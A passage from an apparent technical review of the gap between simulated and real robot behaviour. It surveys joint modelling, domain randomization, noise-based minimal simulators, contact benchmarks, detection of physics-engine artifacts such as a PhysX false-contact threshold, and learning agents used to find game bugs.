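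Suppose a controller corrects a fraction g of a joint's error at each step, but on the real robot it acts on the error from one step earlier. If g = 1 and the joint starts at rest with an error of 1, the errors run 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and so on, and the joint shakes forever. With g = 0.3 it settles. In a simulator that leaves out the delay, g = 1 removes the whole error in one step, so an optimizer will pick it despite the shaking it causes on the real robot.

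### Where a simulated hand differs from a real one

In *Closing the Reality Gap*, Dong, He and colleagues (2025) trained policies for a five-fingered hand with 12 motors and sorted the differences between simulation and reality into four groups.

| Gap | In the simulator | On the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | exact positions of the object and joints | noisy estimates, changing light, fingers that block the camera's view |
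| Actuators | motors that deliver the commanded force at once | delays, friction, play between the gears, less force at high speed |
| Contact | rigid bodies with simplified shapes | soft materials, varying friction, many contacts at once |
| New situations | the objects and states seen in training | other materials, shapes and weights, with errors that build up |

The loss of force at high speed has a simple form. A motor of this type can deliver at most

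τ₀ × (1 − speed / top speed)

where τ₀ is the torque, or turning force, it can produce at a standstill. At half its top speed it has half its torque left. A simulator without this limit lets a finger move fast and push hard at the same time, and a policy can come to depend on doing both.

Dong and colleagues write that policies that learn to pick objects up from a table often exploit unrealistic friction in the simulator, for instance by holding an object in a precarious pinch between two fingers. To prevent this, they turned the simulated hand to face upward and trained it to catch falling objects, which favours a grip with the whole hand. This removed the advantage of a two-finger pinch without making the simulated friction more accurate.

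For a second task, turning a cube in the hand, the policy received readings from 120 touch sensors on each fingertip, which the software condensed into a total force and a centre of pressure. The simulator used a simple model of touch, in which the force on a sensor was the depth it sank into the object times a constant. On the real hand, without further training, the best policy averaged 25.1 consecutive 90-degree turns over ten trials, with a range from 8 to 55. Without touch sensing, the average was 1.1.

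Touch lets the policy respond to what the cube actually does, so errors in the simulated physics matter less. But the comparison took place on the real hand, and the policy without touch may also have done worse because it learned less in simulation. Difficulty in learning does seem to affect the results, since the average fell to 2.9 when Dong and colleagues kept the physics the same but described the cube's orientation with numbers that can jump abruptly, which makes learning harder.

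### Simulated impacts and recorded ones

Researchers have often judged the realism of simulated contact by eye. Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021), in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, compared three engines with recordings of 550 real tosses of a 10-centimetre acrylic cube onto a wooden table. For each engine, a search program adjusted the friction, stiffness and damping until the simulated tosses matched the recorded ones as closely as possible. The results table shows the average remaining errors and the best-fitting friction value for each engine. In a separate test, the researchers tilted the surface and measured the real friction as 0.18.

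| Engine | Position error | Rotation error | Best-fitting friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 1.4 cm | 16.5° | 0.10 |
| Bullet | 1.5 cm | 16.5° | 0.36 |
| MuJoCo | 2.5 cm | 21.7° | 0.22 |

Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet all reproduced most tosses of a real cube well, but a few tosses went badly wrong, which raised the standard deviation of the rotation error to about 20 degrees. Drake and Bullet produced too little bounce, so a simulated cube sometimes slid to a stop where the real one bounced and landed on another face. MuJoCo produced more bounce, but its contacts were softer and lasted longer. Shortening the time step below 1/1480 of a second didn't help any engine, so the error came from the contact models, not the step length. Many of the tosses that all three engines simulated poorly involved a scraping impact on an edge or corner.

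Fitting a simulator's parameters to one kind of motion can make it less accurate for another. Bullet matched the tosses best with twice the real friction, presumably because the excess compensated for some other error in how it handles impacts. On a slope, where there are no impacts, the excess would only make the simulation less accurate. The real cube starts to slide when the slope reaches about 10 degrees, while a cube with Bullet's fitted friction would not slide until about 20. A policy that learned in that simulator to carry the cube on a tray tilted between those angles would drop it in reality.

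Acosta and colleagues also replayed 22 recorded jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot, in Drake and MuJoCo. For 50 milliseconds around each landing, both engines predicted the robot's vertical speed closely, and a wide range of stiffness and damping values worked about equally well. But when Cassie landed on the backs of its feet, the simulated robot twisted too sharply, possibly because both engines treat a contact as a set of points, whereas a real patch of rubber resists twisting.

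These results are evidence about ordinary motion. A policy that gains reward from corner impacts would produce them far more often than random tosses of a cube do.

### Fitting the simulator to the robot

The most direct response to the reality gap is to measure the robot and correct the simulator. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) did this for the four-legged robot ANYmal in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*. Ordinary mechanics describes the robot's rigid legs well, but its 12 joints are more difficult to model. Each has a motor that acts through gears and a spring, with layers of software in between, and a command turns into torque only after several delays that are hard to express as equations.

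The researchers therefore trained a small neural network to predict the torque at each joint. To collect data, they moved the robot's feet in waves of different sizes and speeds, pushed the robot by hand, and recorded all 12 joints 400 times a second. This gave more than a million samples in less than four minutes. For each joint, the network received the speed and the distance from the commanded position at the current moment and 10 and 20 milliseconds earlier. The joints can produce up to 40 newton metres of torque, and the network's average error was 0.74 newton metres, compared with 3.55 for an ideal motor model that responds instantly.

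Hwangbo and colleagues then trained walking policies with three versions of the joints but otherwise identical methods. Policies trained with the ideal motor fell before completing a single step on the real robot. So did policies trained with a detailed set of equations that included the motor's actual control software and that the researchers had tuned for more than a week. In both cases the legs shook violently, much like the joint with g = 1, probably because the models had the delays wrong. The policy trained with the learned joints walked for five minutes without a failure. Another policy with the learned joints, trained for speed, reached 1.58 metres per second in simulation and 1.5 on the robot, 25 percent above ANYmal's previous record.

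The network's error rose to 0.97 newton metres on recordings of the trained policies, because they moved the joints in ways the original four minutes of data had covered less well. The larger error did no visible harm in this case. The rest of the simulator did not have to be exact either, because every policy trained on 30 versions of the robot with randomly altered weights and dimensions.

### Noise that makes bad details useless

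Fitting a simulator to a real robot takes more work as robots and tasks grow more complicated. In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, Jakobi (1997) observed that a simulator has to be accurate only about the things a controller uses, and proposed leaving most of the simulator inaccurate and preventing controllers from relying on the inaccurate parts.

The builder models only a few features of the real world that are enough for the task, such as how the wheels respond to the motors. The simulator's other details are invented because the program needs them to run. The builder varies these invented details at random between trials, so widely that a controller can score well in every trial only by ignoring them. The modelled features also vary between trials, but only by about as much as the builder thinks they might be wrong, so controllers learn to tolerate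 errors of that size.

The variation has to happen between trials because a controller can come to rely on noise that is always present at the same strength, as the light-seeking controller did with its excess noise.

Jakobi tested the method with a memory task for the Khepera. The robot drives down a corridor, passes a light on one side, and has to turn toward that side at a T-junction. The simulator had about 300 lines of code and two small tables of numbers. It did not model a complete T-maze, because the robot's infrared sensors reach only about 8 centimetres and almost everywhere in the maze give the same readings as in an endless straight corridor, which is much easier to simulate. In a second task, a camera on a larger robot had to tell a triangle from a square and steer toward the triangle. Jakobi reports that, on both tasks, controllers that reliably scored well in simulation were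 extremely robust in reality. In later work, the same approach produced a controller for a walking robot with sixteen motors.

Speed was a large part of simulation's appeal. An earlier team had needed 65 hours to evolve simple collision avoidance on a physical Khepera robot. But too much variation in the simulator can stop evolution from finding any controller that works. The builder also has to notice every detail that exists only in the simulator, and some are subtle. For example, if a real sensor returns values between 0 and 13 but the simulator always returns 7, a controller may come to rely on the 7.

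### Training across many simulators

Domain randomization applies the same idea on a larger scale. The program draws friction, masses, motor strength, delays and other settings at random for each simulated episode, so the policy has to work across all of them. OpenAI made the method famous in 2018 with a humanlike robot hand that turned a block to match a series of target positions. A policy trained with all the randomizations reached a median of 13 targets in a row on the real hand, compared with 0 for a policy trained without any. OpenAI later extended the method to a Rubik's Cube.

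Dong and colleagues also used domain randomization for their hand. At the start of each episode, their program drew new values for each motor's strength, the play in its gears and its loss of force at high speed, as well as for the object's friction and bounce. They credit much of the policy's stability to this randomization. On the real hand, they tested policies with different sensory inputs and rewards, but none trained without randomization, so the 25.1 turns are a result of the whole method and don't show how much randomization contributed.

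Randomization takes more training. OpenAI's policy needed about 100 years of simulated experience to learn the task with all the randomizations, compared with about 3 years without them. Randomization can also make the final policy worse. In the joint example, suppose the delay might be zero, one or two steps. With a two-step delay, any g above about 0.62 makes the shaking grow, so a controller that has to be safe at every delay must use a smaller g. With g = 0.3, 17 percent of the error remains after five steps if the real joint has no delay, whereas a controller built for that joint would remove all of it in one step. Hwangbo and colleagues mention the same loss of performance in robots but don't quantify it.

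A policy with memory, such as OpenAI's, can avoid part of this loss by estimating the delay from how the joint reacts and adjusting to it. But randomization cannot prepare a policy for an error that every version of the simulator shares. If a simulated fingertip can never resist twisting, for example, randomizing its friction does not teach the policy how a real fingertip behaves. Acosta and colleagues note that randomization works best when the ranges are narrow and the rest of the simulator is accurate, and that engineers rarely randomize contact properties other than friction.

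### Scoring candidates by how well they transfer

In 2013 Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux published a method that steers the search away from a simulator's errors instead of correcting them. They suspected that the best behaviours in a simulator often score well because of things it models badly. Their evolutionary algorithm therefore gave each candidate two scores, one for its performance in simulation and one for how closely its behaviour on the real robot was expected to match the simulation.

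To avoid running every candidate on the robot to measure the second score, the algorithm tried only a few there and recorded how far each departed from the simulation. It then estimated the departure of the others from how similar their simulated behaviour was to that of the tested candidates. If a hopping gait had failed badly on the robot, other hopping gaits received a poor estimate.

Both scores are necessary because a robot that stands still behaves almost identically in simulation and reality, so selecting for transfer alone would produce robots that do nothing. The algorithm kept every candidate that no other beat on both scores, which let the researchers choose between faster gaits and slower ones that were more likely to transfer. With about ten tests on the physical robot, the method found controllers that worked for a small wheeled robot and for a four-legged walker with eight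 motors.

This method works even if nobody knows what is wrong with the simulator, which is a clear advantage over fitting and over Jakobi's noise. But its estimates are reliable only near behaviours that the robot has already tried. If the search finds an entirely new kind of glitch, exposing it requires another real test, which could damage the robot.

### Permitting only demonstrated contacts

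*ConCent* (Kim, Saito and colleagues, 2026) restricts the policy to contacts that a real robot has made. The task was to pick up a 40-millimetre block and push it into a 42-millimetre square hole. If the block catches on the rim, it twists in the gripper and the attempt fails.

The method begins with a single real demonstration, recorded by a depth camera. In the simulator, clusters of small spheres represent the surfaces of the block and the box. A search program replays the recorded movements and shifts the spheres near the points of contact to make the simulated block move more like the real one. This reduced the average error in the block's position during insertion from 13.1 to 9.1 millimetres. The program then replays the demonstration and records which surfaces touch at each stage, first the gripper and the block, later the block and the inside of the hole.

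That list defines the reward for reinforcement learning. At each stage, the reward rises as the listed surfaces come closer together. The pair furthest apart sets the amount, so the policy cannot score by closing the easy contacts and leaving the hard one open. Of the 512 spheres, only the 78 that touched something in the demonstration produce forces in the simulator. The others produce a penalty if they come too close. A collision that never occurred in the demonstration therefore cannot give the block a useful push, whereas a contact solver's correction did give the seekers one in hide-and-seek.

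On the real robot, each version attempted 20 insertions from the same starting positions. All used the same policy to pick up and align the block.

| Version | Successful insertions |
|---|---|
| Full method | 16 of 20 |
| Fitted contact surfaces, hand-designed reward | 10 of 20 |
| Unfitted surfaces, hand-designed reward | 6 of 20 |
| Unfitted surfaces, reward for demonstrated contacts | 4 of 20 |

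The difference between 16 and 6 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 16 and 10 is less certain with so few attempts. Rewarding the demonstrated contacts did not help when the simulated surfaces were in the wrong place, which makes sense because the policy then learned to make contacts that do not exist on the real box. Kim and colleagues tested only this one kind of insertion, with a simple gripper. Rewarding only the demonstrated contacts also means the policy gets no reward for finding a better way to insert the block if that way uses a contact missing from the demonstration.

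### Whether more fidelity means better transfer

The ANYmal experiments are strong evidence that fidelity can decide whether a policy transfers, since only the joint model differed and the robot either walked or fell immediately. The early Khepera experiments also support this. Jakobi and colleagues ran evolution five times at each of three noise levels and scored how closely the real behaviour matched the simulated behaviour, out of ten. With the measured amount of noise, the average scores were 8.0 for avoiding obstacles and 7.8 for seeking light. With no noise they were 6.2 and 5.6, and with double noise 6.8 and 5.4. However, the researchers assigned the scores themselves, and the Khepera is unusually easy to simulate.

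However, a more detailed simulator is not always more faithful. The equations for ANYmal's joints were far more detailed than the ideal motor model, but the robot fell just as soon under the resulting policies. Better average accuracy doesn't guarantee fidelity either, as most of Singh's retrained simulators showed.

A crude simulator can be enough if the policy cannot exploit its errors. In *TDC*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to open a microwave, insert a peg, wipe a whiteboard and open a door, without trying to simulate contact forces accurately or randomizing them. Their policy uses camera images to choose where the arm should go and in which directions it should push, hold firm or give way. For wiping, the arm should push against the board, hold firm along it, and give way if the eraser tilts. These directions follow from the shape of the task. A person sets the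 pushing force, 4 newtons in this case, and a controller on the real arm adjusts the motion to the force it measures.

The policy succeeded in 95 percent of 80 real attempts. Two other designs, which take measured forces as input, succeeded in only 1 and 5 percent after training on simulated demonstrations. The forces seem to be what failed to transfer. On the peg and whiteboard tasks, for which Yang and colleagues also had real demonstrations, the same two designs succeeded in 58 and 53 percent of attempts after training on the real demonstrations, but in only 3 and 10 percent after training on simulated ones.

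The simulator in this experiment modeled forces crudely, but it took the objects' shapes from three-dimensional scans of the real ones. The policy also learned by imitating a scripted expert rather than by seeking a high score, so its training did not reward it for finding errors in the contact forces. A reinforcement learning agent in the same simulator might have found one. Jakobi's 300-line simulator shows that a crude simulator can also work with an optimizer that seeks high scores, provided that the crude parts change too often for the optimizer to exploit them.

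A simulator therefore needs to be accurate about whatever the policy can sense, use and gain from. ANYmal's policies made every movement through the joints, so an error in simulating them affected every step. For Cassie's landings, many different stiffness values gave nearly the same motion, so measuring the stiffness more exactly would have helped little.

### A circuit that evolved without a simulator

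Running the search on real equipment removes the reality gap, but the search can still find something unplanned. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell of the University of Sussex described how they tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal, by running an evolutionary algorithm on physical electronics. A computer opened and closed switches that connected transistors on a board, measured each circuit's output, and bred from the circuits whose output came closest to the desired oscillation.

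Some circuits scored well without generating their own oscillation. They worked as radio receivers, using the board's wiring as an aerial to pick up signals from nearby computers and amplifying them. Nobody had provided an aerial or considered radio waves part of the experiment. A circuit simulator would almost certainly have left out radio waves, so evolution could not have used them in simulation.

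Bird and Layzell's circuit evolved on a physical board, so its reliance on radio signals from nearby computers came from a flaw in the score, not a simulator error. The score measured the output but not where the signal came from. Such a circuit still has a transfer problem, because it stops working in a room without those computers. Jakobi pointed out that evolution in the real world can build on any feature of its surroundings, "whether or not we have thought of it", and that a minimal simulation gives up this freedom in exchange for behaviour that does not depend on one particular place. The remedy for a simulator's invented details, which is to vary them between trials, would also have worked on the physical board. If Bird and Layzell had shielded the board from radio signals in some trials, a receiver could not have scored well in all of them.

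## Testing whether a result depends on a simulator error

The most direct way to test whether a policy relies on a simulator error is to run it on the real system, but that takes time and can break a robot. Engineers can catch many simulator errors earlier with faster, safer tests, some of which need only a record of the simulated motion.

### Limits on energy, speed and overlap

A program can check after every step whether the motion is physically possible. A creature should not gain more energy than its motors supply, a check that Sims's twitching swimmers would have failed. An object that falls 20 centimetres should not exceed 2 metres per second, and two stiff bodies should not overlap by more than a small fraction of their size.

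Zhou and colleagues checked 13 small scenes of falling bodies, with no robot, against a speed limit. In one scene, a heavy cube lands on a light one. PhysX let the cubes overlap by 32 millimetres and then threw the light one out at 63 metres per second, 4.7 times the maximum speed falling could produce. In MuJoCo, nothing in that scene moved faster than 3.2 metres per second.

Other checks use equations that must hold whatever the policy does. For example, if a simulator reports an angle as a cosine and a sine, their squares must add to 1. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, planted 15 faults, such as a mass of 1.3 instead of 1.0, in two simple simulated machines. Their program detected all 15 and identified the equation that each fault broke. It detected 12 when the measurements were slightly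 noisy.

A limit has to be looser than the simulator's ordinary error, so it can miss smaller faults. Acrobot, a simulated double pendulum that is a common test task, advances by 0.2 seconds per step. At that step size, its energy drifts by about 0.36 percent, which was enough to mask a 30 percent error in a mass. With a step of 0.05 seconds, the drift was about 850 times smaller, and the program detected an error of 0.1 percent.

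*PHYFU* (Xiao, Liu and Wang, 2023) automatically searched for errors in four physics engines, including ones from Google and NVIDIA. In a system without friction or chaos, two different starting states cannot lead to the same final state under the same outside forces. *PHYFU* varied the starting states to test whether the engines followed this rule, and also checked the gradients they compute for training. In about 20 days it found 5,932 inputs that produced wrong results.

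Friction breaks the rule, because two blocks that start at different speeds can slide to a stop at the same place. The method therefore excludes most of what happens when a robot touches something. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael's method has a similar limitation, since it produced no usable equations for the half-cheetah, the environment where agents discovered the runaway cartwheel.

### Scripts with a known result

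A short script can test a simulator without any training. For example, it can check that nothing moves when a policy sends no commands, and that an agent standing on a box cannot drag the box along. Scripting the second check in hide-and-seek would have revealed box surfing before any of the 380 million games were played. But a script can only check for behaviour that someone has thought of, and Baker and colleagues did not expect box surfing.

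A script that takes no actions is the easiest to write, and it can reveal simulator errors. The LIBERO robot tasks, which run on MuJoCo, come with 2,000 stored starting scenes. Zhou and colleagues ran them without a policy and found that 650 begin with objects inside the floor or table, up to 38 millimetres deep. MuJoCo pushes the objects out at up to 1.8 metres per second. The error did little harm because the objects come to rest before the policy acts. One policy succeeded in 96.2 percent of the episodes that began this way and 94.8 percent of the others.

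Running a script that should succeed is just as useful. If the script is given the exact position of every object and follows a sensible plan but still fails, the simulator may be at fault.

### A smaller time step

If a policy gains from integration error, its advantage should shrink as the time step does. With a step of 1 millisecond instead of 10, the energy of the spring under explicit Euler grows by about 10 percent per second instead of nearly tripling. The policy must still act at the same intervals of simulated time, or the test also changes its reaction speed. Halving the step roughly doubles the computing time.

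*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Event-Driven Multi-Agent Decision Processes* (2017) tested policies without a fixed time step. The policies were trained with steps of 0.1 to 10 seconds, then run in a simulator that jumps directly from one event to the next. Those trained with steps longer than one second did substantially worse in that simulator.

A smaller time step does not fix mistakes in the simulator's rules, such as the one that allows box surfing. With hard contact, it can even make the motion more violent. That change is still evidence of simulator error, since real motion does not depend on the time step.

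### Small random disturbances

Deterministic simulators let an optimizer succeed by memorizing a sequence of actions. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) shows this with the Brute, an algorithm for Atari games that remembers the sequences it has tried and follows the best one, with occasional random changes. It averaged 6,909 points in Asterix, about twice as many as DQN, a neural network that responds to the screen.

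The researchers then made the actions "sticky". At each step, the game had a 25 percent chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The Brute's score fell to 308, while DQN's fell only from 3,501 to 3,123. A trick that needs 20 exact changes of input, each on its own frame, has a 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 percent, chance of working under these conditions.

Adding a random wait at the start is a weaker test because the game remains deterministic afterwards. The Q\*bert agent apparently still reached the blinking platforms in 8 of 30 games with such waits.

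Adding disturbances tests whether a behaviour is fragile, not whether it relies on false physics. The wall jump in Super Mario Bros. would often fail under sticky actions, although it works on the real console. Twitching through simulated water needs no exact timing, so it would probably still work under disturbances even though it relies on false physics.

### The same policy in a second engine

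Two engines written by different people are less likely to contain the same mistake. *UniLab* (2026) describes a test in which researchers trained policies for the humanoid robot G1 in one of two engines and ran them in the other. In walking, dancing and flipping off a wall, every policy completed all 100 episodes in both engines. In a shuttle run, success fell from 100 to 92 percent with the transfer in one direction and from 97 to 91 percent in the other. None of these skills seems to rely heavily on an error in just one of the engines.

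When a policy fails in the second engine, the test does not identify which engine is wrong. *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?* (2020) compared engines on tasks that included the half-cheetah. According to *A Review of Nine Physics Engines for Reinforcement Learning Research* (2024), agents trained in MuJoCo still performed in the other engines, while agents trained in PyBullet did not transfer at all. The PyBullet agents may have relied on that engine's peculiarities or learned a narrower skill that any change would disrupt.

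Moving a task to another engine can also remove the behavior that needs testing. In *Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization* (2026), researchers moved a mug-grasping policy from PhysX to the Newton engine. To get stable contacts, they simplified the shapes of the gripper pads and the handle, and they used a standard motion to lift the mug. The test therefore covered how the policy approaches and closes on the handle, but not whether the grasp would hold during the policy's own lift.

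At best, results in a second simulator predict real-world results. *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026) describes a policy that succeeded in more than 90 percent of attempts both in a second simulator with more accurate soil and on a real excavator. A version trained without the main randomization succeeded in less than 20 percent of attempts in both.

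Engines can still share an error, as Drake and MuJoCo do when both treat a patch of rubber as a set of points. Only a test on the real system rules out a shared error, just as playing a run back on a console rules out an emulator fault. But physical trials are few, and a policy that fails a quarter of the time has about a 6 percent chance of succeeding ten times in a row. A failure on the robot also seldom reveals its cause.

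### A can that flies out of its basket

Zhou and colleagues combined several of these tests in SimuGuard, a program that attaches to a robot benchmark and records every physics step. Their main experiments used RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark that runs on PhysX in 4-millisecond steps. In one episode, the model LingBot-VA placed a can in a basket and let go. Within a single step, the can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although the robot was not touching it. The can flew out, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

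SimuGuard detects contact artifacts, which are sudden motions that begin at a contact and that neither the robot's push nor gravity explains. Detection has three stages. SimuGuard first selects objects that touched something in the last 40 milliseconds, move faster than 0.5 metres per second, and changed velocity by at least 0.35 metres per second in one step. Gravity alone changes velocity by only 0.04 metres per second per step. The object must also travel at least 4 centimetres within 240 milliseconds, and either fly free or keep hitting its container violently.

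The second stage removes ordinary falls. It keeps an event only if the object's top speed just afterward is more than 1.5 times the speed it would have reached in free fall from its earlier height. In a task that involves dropping bottles into a bin, this removed all 20 events from the first stage.

The third stage deals with pushes that reach the object indirectly. If the robot shoves a basket across the floor, the bread inside moves at the basket's speed. SimuGuard discards the event unless the object moves at least 1.5 times as fast as whatever is carrying it.

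A person still has to check the detector's results. Five robotics engineers judged 37 of 40 flagged clips from the can task physically implausible, and none of 20 clips chosen as difficult counterexamples. On two other benchmarks, RoboLab and RoboDojo, fewer than a third of the checked flags were real errors. The detector also misses errors that cause no sudden motion, such as exaggerated friction that lets a simulated hand hold an object in a precarious pinch.

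### Replaying an episode with one change

To learn whether an artifact decided an episode, Zhou and colleagues had to repeat the episode without it and keep everything else the same. SimuGuard rebuilds the scene from its random seed and resends the recorded motor commands from the first step. It doesn't load a save state, as makers of tool-assisted speedruns would, because PhysX cannot restore one exactly once bodies are touching. SimuGuard also restores hidden values that affect the outcome. In LIBERO, all 400 replays matched the original in every recorded digit, but none of 33 matched when one value that MuJoCo's solver carries from step to step was not restored.

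With exact replay, any difference after a change must come from that change. Zhou and colleagues first changed a physics setting from the start of the episode, but this also prevented failures that contained no artifact. They then changed the setting only 0.1 seconds before the artifact. Limiting the speed at which PhysX separates overlapping bodies to 1 metre per second turned 18 of 21 failures in the can task into successes. Making the can ten times as heavy did so for 14, and using more solver iterations for 12. Only the speed limit kept the can slow, which suggested that an overlap caused the artifact.

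PhysX did report one. Across 99 artifacts in the can task, the median overlap between can and basket was 21.5 millimetres. To remove this in one step, the can has to move at

0.0215 m / 0.004 s ≈ 5.4 metres per second

and its measured change in velocity was 4.36. But the can had moved less than a millimetre during the step. In the 35 episodes that the researchers traced, the two pieces that supposedly overlapped were typically 15 millimetres apart.

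The false overlap came from a fixed threshold. PhysX builds the can and the basket from convex pieces and uses small triangles to find the closest points of two pieces. It ignores triangles with almost no area, because they give no reliable direction. For a triangle with corners a, b and c, version 5.3.1 does this if

|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³ ≈ 1.19 × 10⁻⁷

where |ab × ac| is twice the triangle's area in square metres. A right triangle with two sides of 1.8 centimetres gives (0.018 × 0.018)² ≈ 1.05 × 10⁻⁷, so PhysX rejects a triangle the size of a fingernail. With lengths in centimetres, the same triangle would give 10.5 and easily pass.

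Small pieces of a thin wall often fall below the threshold. The search then stops before it finds the closest points, and PhysX may select the face on the far side of the wall. The can then appears to be inside the wall, at a depth equal to the real gap plus the wall's thickness. The contact solver pushes the can out as if the overlap were real.

PhysX 5.4.0 uses a much smaller threshold, 2⁻⁴⁶. Zhou and colleagues recomputed 24 recorded contacts outside the simulator. PhysX returned all 20 false contacts with the old threshold and none with the new one, while the four real overlaps kept their depth. This is unusually direct evidence because only one constant changed.

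The smaller threshold does not correct every false contact. RoboDojo runs PhysX on a GPU, where the code that computes contacts differs from the CPU version. In one RoboDojo episode, the GPU version computed an overlap of about 13 millimetres between a tube and a rack, while the CPU version computed none.

### How the false contact affected the benchmark

The artifacts were concentrated in five RoboTwin tasks that involve baskets or bowls with thin walls. An artifact appeared in 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures on these tasks, compared with 12 of its 146 failures on the other 45 tasks.

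The benchmark's own demonstrations failed in the same way. Before it tests a policy on a scene, RoboTwin runs a script that knows where every object is, and it skips the scene if the script fails. In the can task it skipped 22 scenes, and in 16 of them the script's attempt contained an artifact. With the limit on separation speed, 13 of those 16 attempts succeeded. The false contacts therefore affected both which scenes policies were tested on and how they scored.

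With the smaller threshold, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes on the five tasks, up from 89, and none of the 100 episodes contained an artifact. Its result on 39 other tasks barely changed, going from 721 successes in 780 episodes to 719. A second model, HyVLA, improved from 269 to 290 successes in 300 episodes on the five tasks.

Zhou and colleagues also tested five models on a physical two-armed robot, after training each one further on real demonstrations.

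| Model | Released engine | Repaired engine | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 89 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 24 of 30 |
| InternVLA-A1 | 86 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 23 of 30 |
| LingBot-VLA | 82 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 21 of 30 |
| HyVLA | 90 of 100 | 94 of 100 | 20 of 30 |
| StarVLA | 60 of 100 | 71 of 100 | 10 of 30 |

The rank correlation with real-robot results rose from 0.40 in the released engine to 0.97 in the repaired one. The improvement is probably real, but the 0.97 depends on very small differences in success rate. Over all 300 episodes in the repaired engine, HyVLA's success rate is 96.7 percent, which would put it ahead of LingBot-VLA and lower the correlation to about 0.87. On RoboDojo, removing the artifacts did not change the order of the eight models, and the correlation with their real results stayed at 0.81.

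### Four ways to score the same benchmark

An engine cannot always be repaired, so Zhou and colleagues compared four ways to score a benchmark that contains artifacts. Each method depends on a different assumption. The percentages are success rates on the five container tasks.

| Method | Assumption | LingBot-VA | HyVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every episode as recorded | every failure is the policy's fault | 83.1% | 90.0% |
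| Replay the flagged episodes with a brief speed limit | the policy would have chosen the same actions | 87.3% | 91.0% |
| Leave out the flagged episodes | they were as hard as the others | 98.0% | 95.6% |
| Run new episodes with the limit always on | the limit changes nothing the task needs | 87.1% | 78.4% |

LingBot-VA originally succeeded in 216 of 260 episodes, and 59 episodes contained an artifact. In the replays, 21 failures became successes and 10 successes became failures, raising the total to 227 (87.3 percent). Excluding the 59 episodes with artifacts instead gives 197 successes in 201 episodes (98.0 percent), which is probably too high if artifacts tend to occur in harder episodes.

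The replay limits only the ejected object, from 0.1 seconds before the artifact until 0.2 seconds after it. Zhou and colleagues applied the same limit to 133 episodes without an artifact, and none of the outcomes changed. They prefer this score when they cannot repair the engine, although a policy might have reacted differently if the can had stayed in the basket.

Keeping the limit on throughout had mixed effects. LingBot-VA did better with cans and bowls, but its success rate at placing other objects in a basket fell from 90 to 50 percent, and HyVLA's fell from 95 to 45.5 percent. Zhou and colleagues say only that the limit "changes the task". Success probably fell because the limit also slows the correction of real overlaps. At 1 metre per second, PhysX can remove at most 4 millimetres of overlap per step. A deeper overlap, perhaps between a gripper and an object, lasts for several steps,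 which the models had not encountered in training.

In this benchmark the simulator error mostly hurt the policies. Artifacts occurred in 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures but only 19 of its 216 successes. Some of those 19 runs succeeded because a can happened to land back in the basket. The audit tested finished models, so no search was selecting for the error. If an optimizer had been rewarded for throwing a can as far as possible, that reward would have favored the same false contact.

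### Using optimizers to find bugs

Game companies use this tendency by training agents to find errors before players do. *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues, 2021) describes an early experiment at Electronic Arts. The researchers built a small level in which one wall looked solid but had no collision shape, and rewarded agents for moving toward a series of goals. The learning agents found that they could walk through the wall, while a scripted tester went around it because it followed the level's navigation mesh, a map of where characters are supposed to walk.

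In a second level, the agents found all five places where a player would get stuck. Such places are often outside the navigation mesh, so a scripted tester rarely visits them. The researchers had planted these faults, and the agents needed between 50 million and a billion frames of training, depending on the level. The experiment is therefore good evidence that learning can find this type of bug, but weak evidence of how many unknown bugs it would find in a finished game. According to *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), EA later used reinforcement learning for difficult navigation in Battlefield 2042 and Dead Space, and kept scripted bots for other behaviour.

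An agent trained for the highest score tends to find one trick and stop exploring. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker from scratch 20 times against the goalkeeper in EA's ice hockey game NHL 26, and every run settled on one of the same two shots. Developers would normally have to fix the goalkeeper's weaknesses against those shots before another run could reveal more.

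The program trained a series of agents to find different ways of scoring. After each agent finished training, the program recorded its usual type of shot and its average shooting position over 100 goals. Later agents received no reward for the same type of shot within 2 metres of that position. The agents could act only once every five frames, to keep the results within human ability.

In the first experiment, six of the strategies matched ones that human testers had found in sessions lasting hours. A run of 30 agents took 48 hours on one computer. Some agents scored without shooting, which the researchers had not expected. Their program recorded a strategy only when an agent took a shot, so at first it failed to exclude these goals.

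People still had to decide which strategies were faults and which were good hockey, and to check repairs by hand. Two runs of the method found partly different strategies, so if a trick does not reappear after a repair, the new run may have missed it. Rerunning an old agent is no better as a test, because any small change in the goalkeeper can make the agent fail even if the weakness remains.

It is generally hard to decide what counts as a bug in a program. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* cites a classifier that recognized damaged textures with 86.8 percent accuracy but wrongly flagged 6.7 percent of normal images. Physics engines are easier to judge because a tester can compare their behavior with physical laws, as Xiao and colleagues did.

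Newer automated testers use language models, which can follow written instructions. The agents in *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (2025) need no training and can take on new tasks when a game changes, whereas a reinforcement learning agent usually must be retrained. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026) gives ordinary coding agents a goal in plain language and has them log the bugs they encounter. It also converts each successful run into a plan that a program can repeat without the language model. Developers could rerun the plan to check whether a fix worked, unless the exploit depends on timing that the fix also changed.

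## Telling superhuman skill from the use of a glitch

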